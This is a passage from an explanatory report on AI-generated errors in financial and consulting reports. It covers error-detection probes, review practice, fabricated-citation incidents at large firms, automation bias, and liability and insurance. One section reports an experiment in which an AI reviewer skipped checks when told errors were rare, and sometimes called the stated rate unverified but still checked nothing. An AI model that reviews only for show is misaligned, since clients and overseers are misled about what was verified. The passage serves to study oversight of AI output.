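Wang compared the probe with signals that any user of the model's output could easily collect, including the probability the model had assigned to its own words and its reply when asked whether its answer was true or false. Wang scored each method by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1.

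Among confident answers, the probe scored 0.68 to 0.77 across the three models and two tests, while the best output signal scored 0.55 to 0.63. The probe was clearly better on FinQA. On the second test, TAT-QA, each model gave at most 74 confident wrong answers, too few to show whether the probe was better. The probe's lead was largest for wrong calculations and wrong signs.

Part of the probe's score of 0.77 may come from superficial features of the text, such as the kind of question. Wang also trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, which had learned nothing. That probe still reached about 0.63 on a smaller set of questions, so it must have used such features.

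A probe that read the model's state just before it began to answer scored 0.70 to 0.73 on confident FinQA answers. Some of the warning is therefore available before the model writes any digits, and a system could use it to send hard questions directly to a person.

A probe needs the model's internal numbers, which providers of commercial models generally don't show to users, so a firm can use one only on models it runs itself. Probes trained on FinQA and used on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 of AUROC and usually did worse than the output signals. A firm would therefore have to mark a large number of its own answers and train a probe for each task. Wang tested only numerical questions and models with eight or nine billion parameters, so the results may not hold for larger models.

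### Choosing which answers to review

A score that is often wrong can still help a firm decide which answers people should check first. Qwen3-8B answered 69.9% of the FinQA questions correctly, so about 301 of every 1,000 answers were wrong. The table applies Wang's results to 1,000 such answers.

| Answers reviewed | Errors found in a random selection | Errors found using the model's own true-or-false verdict | Errors found using the probe | Errors left after using the probe |
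|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 66 | 81 | 220 |
| 200 | 60 | 111 | 135 | 166 |
| 300 | 90 | 151 | 175 | 126 |

A team with time to review 200 answers would see about 135 of the errors, or 45%, if it followed the probe's ranking. About two in three of the answers it reviewed would be wrong, compared with fewer than one in three in a random selection.

The other 800 answers would still contain about 166 errors, or one in five. That rate is too high for published figures, so a firm that used the probe's ranking to declare the remaining answers safe would be misusing it. Reviewing another 100 answers would find about 40 more errors, so each extra hour of review finds fewer errors than the last.

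With a more accurate model, reviewers would miss fewer errors. If only 30 of 1,000 answers were wrong and the probe still ranked 45% of them in the top 200, reviewers would find about 14 errors and miss about 16. They would also have to read 186 correct answers, which makes it harder to stay alert. Exact checks could remove some of the remaining errors with little effort, since a program can compare all 1,000 answers with tagged data where tags exist.

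All these counts assume that reviewers recognise every error they are shown, and people reviewing a model's work often don't.

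## Human review and source checks inside firms

A reviewer needs the source of each statement to check whether a draft is accurate, because reading the draft alone only shows whether it sounds right. The author therefore has to record the sources while writing.

### A full review, step by step

Suppose an analyst uses a model to draft a report on Norwick Tools. A full review would go roughly like this:

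1. The analyst records which tool wrote or changed each passage, and keeps the prompts.
2. The analyst links every number, quotation and citation to a page in a source, or to a calculation that somebody else can repeat.
3. A second person opens each source and checks the company, period, unit and wording.
4. The same person compares the report's figures with one another and looks in the sources for anything important that the draft leaves out.
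5. The analyst corrects or removes whatever failed, and the reviewer signs for the items they opened.
6. The firm keeps the log with a copy of each cited page, because web pages move.

Part of the log might look like this.

| Draft text | Written by | Source | What the reviewer did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue was $480 million | Model | 10-K, income statement | Read the row, the year and "in thousands" | Kept |
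| Revenue grew by 16.7% | Model | Calculation | Divided 80 by 400 | Changed to 20% |
| Management expects "higher demand for cordless tools" in 2026 | Model | 10-K, MD&A | Read the whole paragraph | Removed, because it explains 2025 |
| Norwick is the third-largest US toolmaker | Analyst | Trade association report | Searched for the report | Removed, because no such report exists |

Ghani recommends a similar minimum that includes approved tools, labels that separate AI text from human text, manual source checks and an analytical review of whether the figures make sense together. Such a review would very probably have caught EY's conflicting valuations of unused loyalty points.

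Auditors already do something close to step 3 when they vouch a figure, which means tracing it from the accounts back to the invoice, contract or bank statement behind it. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Co-Writing End-of-Month Financial Reporting. Here’s What that Means for Auditors* tells auditors to do the same with AI output, tracing a final number back through the data, the logic and any manual adjustments.

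Auditors usually vouch a sample, while the review above covers every item. Another difference is that an invoice normally exists before anyone enters it in the accounts, whereas a model can generate a citation to fit a sentence somebody has already written.

Vouching can't find omissions. Every figure in the report on Norwick could come from the 10-K even if the report omitted the $12 million gain on the warehouse. Auditors look for missing items by working in the other direction, from the documents to the accounts, and the reviewer does the same in step 4.

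### What firms say they do

Accounting firms often describe their main control as a "human in the loop". By 2024 the phrase had come to mean that people at every level supervise AI processes and are accountable for them, according to The Trusted Professional's *Firms Report on Who Their ‘Humans in the Loop’ Are*. Deloitte (2026) says its training enables staff to "supervise, validate, and work alongside AI". Such statements describe a firm's intentions, and outsiders can rarely check them against what staff did.

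Deloitte's Australian report is an exception, because the government released some of the letters. The table draws on Deloitte's letter of 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) published, and on DEWR's reply.

| Policy or agreement | What happened |
|---|---|
| Staff review all AI output against source materials | Reviewers corrected some errors and missed others |
| Staff tell the client how they use AI | Deloitte acknowledged that staff had not followed this policy |
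| Staff use an AI tool that the client approved to analyse computer code | Staff also used AI to summarise a court case and to complete citations |

For the last two tasks, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's own chatbot. They gave the tools a list of sources and the draft citations, and asked them to "complete and format" the citations in a particular style. A model asked to complete a reference, rather than just format it, may invent the missing parts. Deloitte's corrected report did not attribute the errors to AI, but the letter did, at least for the citations.

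The report contained an invented quotation attributed to the court case *Amato*. Staff had asked a tool to shorten an existing summary, which may be how the quotation got in, although the letter doesn't say so.

Deloitte's accounts of its own review are hard to reconcile. In the September letter, Deloitte said that the AI output "was subject to review", but six weeks later its chief executive wrote that staff had not followed the appropriate review processes. Both could be true if someone read the output without opening the sources. Deloitte also told the Department of Finance that DEWR knew the cause of the errors. DEWR replied that nobody had told it about AI, and Deloitte withdrew the statement ten days after making it, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. A log of who used which tool, shared with the client, would have prevented that dispute.

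After the errors came out, Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a new review of the report, and staff checked the citations by hand without AI. The partner in charge was leaving the firm by December 2025, and DEWR's secretary told senators that she believed Deloitte had disciplined staff, as *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025) recounts. The Department of Finance asked the firm how it knew that its other work didn't contain similar errors. That is the right question, because correcting one report and punishing its authors doesn't reveal what other teams have published. (The Canadian health plan came out before the Australian scandal, so its false citations don't show that any new controls failed.)

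The other firms have disclosed less. Analytics Insight's *KPMG AI Report Row* reports that KPMG, whose guidelines already told staff to verify sources, started an internal review. According to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*, GPTZero's investigator suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations. This is unconfirmed, but anyone who had opened the JR East press release would have seen the problem. Constantin notes that PwC's US chief was warning companies about misusing AI in the same week that the false footnotes in PwC's Middle East reports became news.

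Approved tools are also a weaker safeguard if firms don't keep the approvals current. The law firm Kingsley Napley (2025), summarising a regulator's review, reports that the UK's six largest audit firms lacked up-to-date certification and monitoring of their AI tools in 2025. Many smaller firms may have no controls at all. Randall reports that only 23% of firms in the Macabacus survey had approved tools, accuracy checks and structured reviews all in place.

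### How well people catch planted errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it appears to vary with the task, the software and whether people are held accountable for the result.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment on a task like checking a filing. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through a crowdworking site and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants had to accept or reject a figure that "the AI" had supposedly extracted from each table. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves, and they scored participants' responses to the last seven, four of which were wrong.

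| Error in the suggestion | Equivalent for Norwick | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | $408 million for $480 million | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 2024 revenue given as 2025 revenue | 77% |
| Figure that breaks a definition in the instructions | Profit from selling tools that includes the warehouse gain | 31% |

Participants could see the source table throughout but still missed nearly a quarter of the figures taken from the wrong cell. A second reviewer might not help much with the hardest errors. If two people each independently caught 31% of them, about 48% would get past both. The real share would probably be higher, since people who misunderstand the same definition miss the same errors.

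A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors than people who liked AI, but also rejected more correct figures.

Beck and colleagues required half the participants to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. These participants rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, which the paper's abstract presents as a loss of engagement. But they also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). Neither score is impressive, since rejecting every suggestion would have scored 57%. Still, a firm that requires reviewers to write a long explanation of every problem should expect them to report fewer problems.

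These participants were not accountants. They earned £1.95 for the task, averaged 48 seconds per scored table and lost nothing if they were wrong. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found much weaker automation bias, or none, in studies where experts did a task from their own jobs.

Expertise doesn't always protect reviewers from wrong AI output, though. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI rating. When the AI was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A mammogram takes more interpretation than a revenue table, so an accountant checking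 a figure against the 10-K should do better. Judging whether a source supports a forecast is closer to the radiologists' task.

### Evidence from auditors

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often accountants, auditors or analysts catch errors planted in AI-generated drafts. The experiments on auditors instead measure how much they rely on AI tools and advice.

Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors who considered a data analysis tool sophisticated could become more inclined towards the conclusion their client preferred. The effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors were not sensitive enough to signs of a misstatement. Such a warning is easy to give, but the experiment tested its effect on judgment, not on finding false figures.

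Two other experiments found the opposite of automation bias. Auditors discounted good advice from specialists when AI had contributed to it (Gies Business, 2026). The researchers think experienced auditors do this because AI threatens their sense of expertise, and they call it "self-protection" in an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026).

An auditor may trust AI too much or too little, but either way still has to open the source. Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026) reports a researcher's view that people tend to assume human oversight works and don't test it. The researcher co-authored a 2026 experimental study of how education experts correct wrong AI marks, but the same tendency exists in accounting.

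### Why a good draft is hard to check

If two of a report's 60 citations are false and a reviewer checks them in random order, the first false one will be, on average, about the twentieth they open. By then the reviewer has spent about an hour confirming that the model was right, and will probably be reading less carefully. People who search for rare things, such as weapons in luggage, miss a larger share of them than people who search for common things. More than half of the scored suggestions in Beck and colleagues' experiment were wrong, so the experiment may underestimate the share of errors that reviewers miss in a mostly correct draft.

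A junior analyst who is unsure of a figure may alert the reviewer with a clumsy sentence or a question in the margin, but a model usually presents an invented figure fluently, with no such sign. Once reviewers have seen Norwick's 2025 revenue given as "$400 million" in the draft, they tend to search the table for that number and may accept it from the wrong column. A firm can avoid this by having the reviewer look up the revenue before seeing the draft's figure.

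David Wood, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, says in Accounting Today's *Humans* that the most common error is a small hallucination that the user copies and pastes without reviewing it.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested whether an AI reviewer misses errors because it doesn't look up the figures or because it doesn't notice that they are wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed briefs that each contained nine figures from recent quarterly filings, and it could look up any of them. Lijo had put a wrong figure in 30% of the briefs. When the prompt gave the true error rate of 30%, the reviewer looked up every figure and let no errors through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, it looked up about two figures per brief on average, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it opened a line that exposed it, so it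 missed errors only when it hadn't looked.

Lijo also tried instructing the model to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo stresses that people may behave differently, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that mandatory checks can become "ceremonial" among accountants too. It is harder to check sources only for show when the reviewer has to log what they found on each page than when they tick a box marked "sources checked".

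Software can also prompt people to check for errors by highlighting possible ones. In an experiment that Fortune (2024) described, strong highlighting helped people find more errors but took longer, and moderate highlighting gave the best balance. Accenture, which took part in that research, was later accused of publishing a paper with invented citations, Cawley reports.

### What checking costs

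Suppose a consultant uses a model to draft a report with 60 citations and saves 12 hours. Three citations turn out to be false, and each takes half an hour to replace. These numbers are illustrative.

| Time to check each citation | Checking | Replacing three | What remains of the 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 7.5 hours |
| 5 minutes | 5 hours | 1.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
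| 10 minutes | 10 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.5 hours |

Three minutes is enough to find a number in a filing that is already open, but ten minutes is more realistic for a book or a long legal judgment. If the model had saved only four hours of drafting, checking every citation would take longer than the time saved if each check averaged more than 2.5 minutes.

Full checking therefore makes AI pointless for some reports, but using a model doesn't always add to the checking a firm does. Some firms already have a second person open every source in a hand-written report. Firms that don't are relying on the author having read the sources, and they lose that assurance when a model supplies them.

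Skipping the check also creates work, usually for somebody else. Lijo calculates a break-even time for fixing an error by dividing the minutes AI saves per task by the extra errors per task. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes over a task chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and 84.5% got it right. Consultants with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60.0% got it right. They saved 11.5 minutes but made 0.245 more errors per task, so AI was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right, and most wrong answers in a client's report take longer.

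Checking the 141 entries in the reference list of Deloitte's Australian report would have taken 23.5 hours at ten minutes each. At an assumed A$500 an hour, the check would have cost A$11,750, about an eighth of the A$97,587 that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations asked the firm to repay.

A better model reduces the cost of checking, but it may not reduce the number of errors that reach clients. Lijo shows this with a simple model of a reviewer who weighs the time spent checking against the cost of a missed error. Checking is worthwhile when the share of drafts with an error is above

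k ÷ (c − r)

where k is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the cost of missing it and r is the cost of repairing it. With k at 5 minutes, c at 600 and r at 10, the threshold is 0.85%. If a new model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the reviewer can sensibly check for less time, and in this calculation the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions, such as at most one important error per draft. But the general point is plausible, because people do check less when they expect fewer mistakes.

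To justify skipping review altogether, a firm would need evidence that the model is below the threshold. Lijo puts the evidence required at 352 checked drafts of the same kind with no errors.

### Checking the riskiest items first

Firms can check some figures and citations more thoroughly than others. A writer in Internal Auditor personally verifies any number used in a decision, a report or compliance work, because models can get totals and percentages wrong. Firms can likewise rank citations by how much damage an error would do and how likely one is, and software can help estimate that likelihood.

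Suppose 12 of a report's 60 citations support its main conclusions. A reviewer spends ten minutes on each of these and one minute on each of the other 48, enough to confirm that the work exists and that the author and title match. This takes 2 hours and 48 minutes, compared with 10 hours if the reviewer spent ten minutes on every citation.

The short check matters because reviewers who rank citations by importance can leave fabricated ones until last. Many of Deloitte's invented works supported background remarks about law and regulation, which a hurried reviewer might reasonably have skipped. A one-minute search of a library catalogue would have raised doubts about the books attributed to Crawford.

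A one-minute check won't reveal whether a real source supports the claim, and unsupported claims were KPMG's more serious problem. The reviewer could also read ten of the 48 in full, chosen at random. If five were misattributed, the sample would have about a 71% chance of including at least one, and finding one would be a good reason to read the rest. Reading the ten adds about an hour and a half, for a total of under four and a half hours.

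Ranking lets some errors through. When Lijo limited the AI reviewer to three of the nine figures, it caught 48% of the planted errors, but it caught all of them when it could check all nine. A firm that checks selectively should record which citations nobody read in full, so that the partner who signs the report knows how much of it was not fully checked.

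## Who is liable for a fabricated figure or citation

If reviewers miss a fabricated figure and someone loses money by relying on it, a court may have to decide who pays. As of December 2026, there appears to be no ruling or public settlement on an investor's claim over a fabricated figure from a language model, so lawyers have to work from older rules on false statements and careless advice, and from recent rulings on expert witnesses and tax advisers who used AI.

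### An investor's loss on Norwick shares

Suppose an analyst at Calder Securities, a fictional US broker, uses a model to draft a report on Norwick Tools. The draft gives 2025 revenue as $512.7 million instead of $480 million, so growth appears to be 28% instead of 20%. The analyst doesn't check the figure, and Calder publishes the report with a buy recommendation. An investor reads it, buys 10,000 shares at $40 and later sells them at $34, losing $60,000.

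The investor has no good claim against Norwick, because its 10-K was right. The remaining possible defendants are the analyst, Calder and the company that supplied the model. Calder is the most likely target, because it probably has more money than the analyst and, unlike the supplier, it chose to publish the figure. The table shows the main routes to compensation.

| Route | Who can claim | Fault required | Must the claimant prove reliance? |
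|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract (England, US states) | Calder's clients | A broken promise, usually a promise to take reasonable care | Not separately, but the breach must have caused the loss |
| Negligent misstatement (England, US states) | People to whom Calder owed a duty of care | Carelessness | Yes |
| Rule 10b-5 (US federal law) | People who bought or sold the shares | Intent to deceive, or recklessness | Yes, though courts sometimes presume it |
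| Section 11 (US federal law) | Buyers of shares issued under a false registration statement | None for the company; other defendants can escape by proving they took care | Usually not |

Except under Section 11, the investor also has to show that the false figure caused the loss. The US Supreme Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that, under Rule 10b-5, having paid too much for the shares isn't enough. Causation would be very hard to show here because Norwick's true revenue was in its 10-K and in every financial database. The share price therefore probably reflected it, and the investor may have paid a fair price despite Calder's mistake. Suppose the shares fell by $1 when Calder corrected its report and by $5 when Norwick's factory workers went on strike. The false figure could then have caused at most $10,000 of the $60,000 loss. The investor would have a stronger case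 if the report had misstated something other investors couldn't look up, such as the sales of a private company.

### Contract and negligence

A client who pays Calder for research can sue for breach of contract. Under English law, a contract for services normally includes an implied promise of reasonable care and skill, and many US contracts contain a similar one. That promise doesn't guarantee that every number is right, so the client has to show that a careful firm would have caught the error. A contract term that requires accurate figures or bans undisclosed use of AI makes a breach easier to prove.

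Firms can also settle a complaint by returning part of the fee, as Deloitte did in Australia. The client then doesn't have to prove a loss, but the refund may be far smaller than the damage. A client who paid Calder $5,000 for research and lost $60,000 would still be $55,000 short after a full refund.

Someone who isn't a client may be able to sue for negligent misstatement, a careless false statement by a person who owed the claimant a duty of care. English courts mainly impose that duty when an adviser knows that a particular person or group will rely on its statement for a particular purpose. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty to investors who bought shares in reliance on a company's published accounts. New York courts similarly require a relationship close to a contract, while some other states protect a somewhat wider group.

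An investor who found Calder's report online would therefore very probably lose a claim against Calder. A pension fund would have a better claim if it had told the analyst that it was considering Norwick shares and the analyst had sent the report in reply. Calder would rely on the disclaimer in its report, though English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable disclaimer.

If Calder did owe a duty, it would be fairly easy to show that it was careless. England's High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work. The ruling doesn't bind analysts, but its reasoning fits them well because a 10-K is the authoritative source for a company's revenue.

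### When the false figure is in a registration statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements, which companies file with the SEC before they sell securities to the public. Calder's report isn't one, so the investor couldn't sue under Section 11. The section could apply if Norwick's own staff had used the model and the $512.7 million figure had reached a prospectus. Registration statements often incorporate a company's 10-Ks by reference, so Section 11 can also cover an error in an annual report.

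Norwick would then be liable even if nobody had been careless. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares could use the due-diligence defence if they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the figure. For parts that an expert, such as the auditor, has certified, directors only have to show that they had no reasonable grounds for doubt. An invented growth rate in the unaudited MD&A could therefore be harder for directors to defend than a wrong number in the audited income statement.

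Section 11 also reverses the burden of proof on causation, so Norwick would have to prove that the strike, rather than the false figure, caused $5 of the fall.

Investors are suing over AI more often, but usually not over fabricated figures. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) reports that AI-related class actions have risen from a handful a year to more than a dozen. Its categories include undisclosed AI risks and failures of AI algorithms, which concern a company's AI business rather than invented numbers in its accounts.

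### Matter of Weber

Courts have looked more closely at AI in expert evidence. The best-known financial example is *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 decision of the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York. Susan Weber managed a trust for her nephew and kept its holiday house in the Bahamas until 2022. The nephew argued that she should have sold it much earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what $250,000 would have been worth in a Vanguard index fund and used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check the calculation. At the hearing, Ranson couldn't remember his prompt, name Copilot's sources or explain how Copilot worked.

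The court tested Copilot by asking for the January 2021 value of $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004. Copilot first answered $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. Asked the same question on two other court computers, it answered $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The court accepted that the differences were small but said that any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

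The three answers were within about 0.3% of one another, but that doesn't show how accurate they were, because the court didn't report the correct value and all three could contain the same mistake. A spreadsheet with fixed inputs would have given the same answer each time, and the other side could have inspected its formula.

The court ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a Frye hearing, New York's test of whether specialists in a field generally accept a method. Ranson insisted that experts on trusts accepted the use of AI tools but couldn't name a publication that supported this.

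Copilot did not decide the case, because the court found no breach of duty by the trustee and had already rejected Ranson's damages calculations for other reasons. The calculations started in 2004, although the trust didn't own the house until 2008, and the later report ignored the $485,000 from the actual sale. *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions To Exclusion* (Dyer, Karim and Park, 2025) leaves out these reasons, which makes Copilot look more important than it was.

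*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that the court didn't need a special rule for AI because experts already have to show their work, whether they use a spreadsheet or a chatbot. I find this persuasive because Ranson would have failed the ordinary test. Other New York courts don't have to follow the ruling, and its definition of AI is so broad that parties could argue that it covers ordinary financial software.

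### Later cases on experts

Dyer and colleagues report that in March 2025 a federal court in Delaware excluded a damages expert in the patent case *Jackson v. Nuvasive*. The expert had used one tool to score the importance of patents but couldn't explain how it calculated the scores. With a second tool, which its maker described as AI-powered, the expert gave every input equal weight without justifying the choice. One input was the number of inventors, which the court doubted was a good guide to a patent's value. The expert was excluded because of an unexplained method rather than an invented figure, and an analyst who couldn't explain a model's valuation would be vulnerable to the same objection.

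In *Khoury v. Intermountain Health Care*, a Utah case about medical billing, the plaintiff's expert used ChatGPT to help draft a report that was apparently full of misquotations and wrong citations. The plaintiff's side learned of this only when the other side questioned him under oath. The case ended in September 2025, before the court decided whether to exclude the expert.

Cases outside finance give some idea of how courts choose a penalty. In January 2025 a federal court in Minnesota excluded an expert's declaration that cited two nonexistent works. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, an expert used Claude to format citations, and one came out false but linked to a real article. The court struck only the paragraph that contained it.

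A party whose expert is excluded can lose the whole case. In *LeDoux v. Outliers*, a nurse sued over allegedly tainted supplements, and a federal court in Washington state excluded her expert in August 2026 for several hallucinated citations. She couldn't get to trial without that evidence, so the court permanently dismissed her claims, according to the Washington State Bar Association's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026). Mealey's *Judge Excludes Expert After AI Errors, Grants Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that her lawyer, who had helped prepare the expert reports, had to pay $3,000. An investor suing Calder would need an expert to estimate the loss and could lose in the same way.

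### False citations in tax cases

In early 2026 the US Tax Court dealt with false citations in *Clinco v. Commissioner*. A restaurant owner was disputing a finding by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that he had underreported receipts by more than $2.2 million. His lawyer cited four cases to argue that the tax notice needed a handwritten signature. The court concluded that AI had probably invented three of them, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A recipe for sanctions*. The volume and page number given for one of the three led to the middle of an unrelated case. The lawyer repeated one of the false citations even after the IRS pointed out the errors.

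In a passage that *Federal Tax Procedure* (2026) reproduces, Judge Mark Holmes called a brief with fabricated citations "a recipe for sanctions", but he imposed none. In Bloomberg Government's *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers* (2026), Holmes says the most prominent penalty available is up to $25,000 for frivolous arguments or delay. A former Justice Department official says in the same article that this penalty may not always fit, because a lawyer can use a false citation to support a legitimate argument. The IRS has also cited a case that doesn't exist, in a motion in *Khoja*, and the judge questioned the IRS attorney about it in March 2026.

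The clearest ruling on accountants is *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), from the UK's First-tier Tribunal. HMRC, the tax authority, had asked the tribunal to dismiss Elden's appeal for missed deadlines, and his chartered accountants, Strauss Phillips & Co, prepared a written argument in response. The firm cited five real cases, and the judge found that three of the summaries were wrong. One summary described a warning against dismissing arguable appeals, but the case was about penalties for late payroll returns.

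The firm initially defended its summaries. It later admitted using AI but blamed rushed human editing for the errors, an explanation the tribunal did not find fully coherent. The tribunal held that AI had produced the summaries and that nobody had checked them carefully enough, which it called "professional incompetence" by any regulated person or firm involved. It let the appeal continue, but required Elden to file the full judgments with his next written argument, along with signed statements about who had checked the argument. Tax Journal lists a later dispute between the firm and HMRC over costs.

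Tribunals have been more lenient with people without training. ICAEW's *Use of AI criticised in tax case* reports that in *Gunnarsson v HMRC* (2025), the Upper Tribunal did not consider a taxpayer without a lawyer "highly culpable" for submitting fictitious material. The tribunal reasoned that he may not have understood that the material was fictitious, which Calder's analyst couldn't easily claim.

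A professional can also face discipline when no client or investor has lost money. The IRS can censure, suspend or disbar tax practitioners, and the Journal of Accountancy says misuse of AI could conceivably lead to this. Discipline wouldn't compensate an investor who had lost money, though a finding of incompetence might help support a negligence claim.

### Careless or reckless?

Rule 10b-5 prohibits false statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities (DLA Piper, 2026). A claimant also has to prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness, so carelessness isn't enough. The model is not a defendant, so a court would presumably examine what the analyst and the firm knew.

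*18.5 Securities—Knowingly and Recklessly*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, defines reckless conduct as "an extreme departure from ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading investors. The defendant must also have known about that danger, or it must have been too obvious to miss.

It makes more sense to ask whether publishing unchecked AI output in disclosure documents is reckless than whether using AI to draft them is. *Can AI Act With Scienter?*, a post on the blog California Corporate & Securities Law, suggests that the second question may be the relevant one, but it is too broad, because a firm that uses AI and checks every figure may be more careful than one that does neither.

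The investor could argue that everyone in finance now knows that models invent figures, and that the analyst could have checked Norwick's revenue in a minute. Revenue is also among the most important numbers in the report. In a 2025 case about the toy company Funko, the Ninth Circuit accepted that executives must have known about problems in an area central to the business. A court might likewise conclude that an analyst who had followed Norwick for years, and had forecast revenue of $475 million, must have noticed that $512.7 million was wrong.

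Calder could reply that the analyst honestly believed the figure and that the tool had usually been right. Skipping the check was bad practice, but many firms have weak controls, so it may not have been an extreme departure from what others do. The Ninth Circuit also requires "some degree of intentional or conscious misconduct". At the start of the case, usually before seeing the analyst's prompts and emails, the investor would have to present facts that strongly suggest such a state of mind.

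On balance, a single unchecked figure looks more like carelessness than recklessness. The case for recklessness would be much stronger if the analyst had ignored a colleague's query or a failed software check, or if Calder had known that its tool often invented revenue figures and kept publishing them.

Courts and tribunals have used the language of both carelessness and recklessness in cases outside securities law. The tribunal in Elden's case described a lack of sufficient care. A US appeals court called a lawyer's conduct "reckless" after she filed a brief with several nonexistent cases, and made her pay $1,000, according to Bloomberg Government.

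A Chinese ruling comes closer to the investor's argument. A court in Hangzhou ordered a blogger to pay 30,000 yuan for an AI-written article that falsely presented an unrelated business as an important subsidiary of a well-known company. The blogger knew the text came from AI and might be wrong, but didn't check it or clearly label it, according to a Workers' Daily article that Securities Times republished in June 2026. The court had to find only ordinary fault, so the ruling doesn't settle whether such conduct would be reckless under US law.

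### Claims against the software supplier

The model's developer would be the hardest defendant to hold liable. In *Janus* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that only the person or entity with ultimate authority over a statement "makes" it under the main false-statement part of Rule 10b-5. Calder, not the developer, had that authority over the report. Product liability law in most US states doesn't cover purely financial losses, and the investor has no contract with the developer.

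Calder does have a contract, but it may not help much. In their standard terms, suppliers of AI tools usually warn that output may be wrong, tell the customer to check it, and cap their own liability, often at roughly the fees paid over a recent period. If Calder had paid $20,000 for the tool in the past year and owed the investor $60,000, such a cap would leave it at least $40,000 short. Large firms may negotiate better terms.

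The same warnings could help the investor show that Calder knew about the danger. In *Matter of Weber*, the court asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court and received a recommendation that experts verify them. The court took this as a sign that the developers recognised the need for human supervision.

Two Chinese rulings suggest that a supplier's liability may depend on whether it also publishes the output. The Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim against the developer of a chatbot that had given wrong information about a university and promised to pay 100,000 yuan if it was mistaken. The court held that the developer had warned users adequately and could not check every answer with current technology. But a court in Nanjing ordered a search platform to apologise after its AI answer falsely said that a man had gone to prison for causing an explosion.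 It treated the platform as the publisher because it had compiled and displayed the answer itself. By that reasoning, a data provider that posts AI summaries of filings on its own pages could be at greater risk of liability than one that only supplies analysts with a chatbot. However, neither case involved financial loss from a false figure.

### What insurers cover

If Calder had to pay the investor, it would probably claim on its professional indemnity insurance, which covers claims over negligent professional work and which US firms usually call errors and omissions cover. According to the insurance broker WTW's *AI isn't just a tech issue* (2026), advice based on AI output is still the firm's own advice. On this view, if the policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer should treat the false revenue figure like any other mistake.

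Some insurers now use "Absolute AI Exclusions", which Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, writing for the law firm Slaughter and May, describe as removing cover for any claim involving the use of AI. The insurer Berkley has added them to its policies for errors and omissions, for directors, and for people who manage other people's assets. Read literally, such an exclusion could apply even if a person had mistyped Norwick's revenue and AI had only corrected the grammar. The result would depend on the exact wording, and no court appears to have ruled on such an exclusion in a case like this.

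According to the law firm Fenwick, a US industry body published a standard exclusion for generative AI in January 2026. It matters less here because it applies to general liability policies, which mainly cover matters such as injury and property damage. Ropes & Gray's *Old policies for new technology* points out that cover for AI losses can differ even between insurers selling the same type of policy. In Australia, Accountancy Insurance's sales page *PI that keeps up with your risks* advertises protection for accountants who relied on AI output when they should not have, but a buyer would need to check the policy itself.

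The difference between carelessness and recklessness matters to insurers as well. Indemnity policies commonly exclude fraud, so if an investor proved securities fraud, Calder might have no insurance to pay the claim. A negligence claim avoids this problem, but the investor would have to show that Calder owed a duty of care. Calder's records of who wrote each passage could help it show that an AI exclusion doesn't apply, but the investor's lawyers could also learn from them that nobody checked the revenue figure.

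## What regulators and professional bodies require

A regulator can penalise Calder Securities for publishing Norwick's false revenue figure, or for having no sensible way to catch it, even if no investor lost money. Most of the rules it would use are older than language models, and regulators' guidance on AI mostly explains how to follow those rules.

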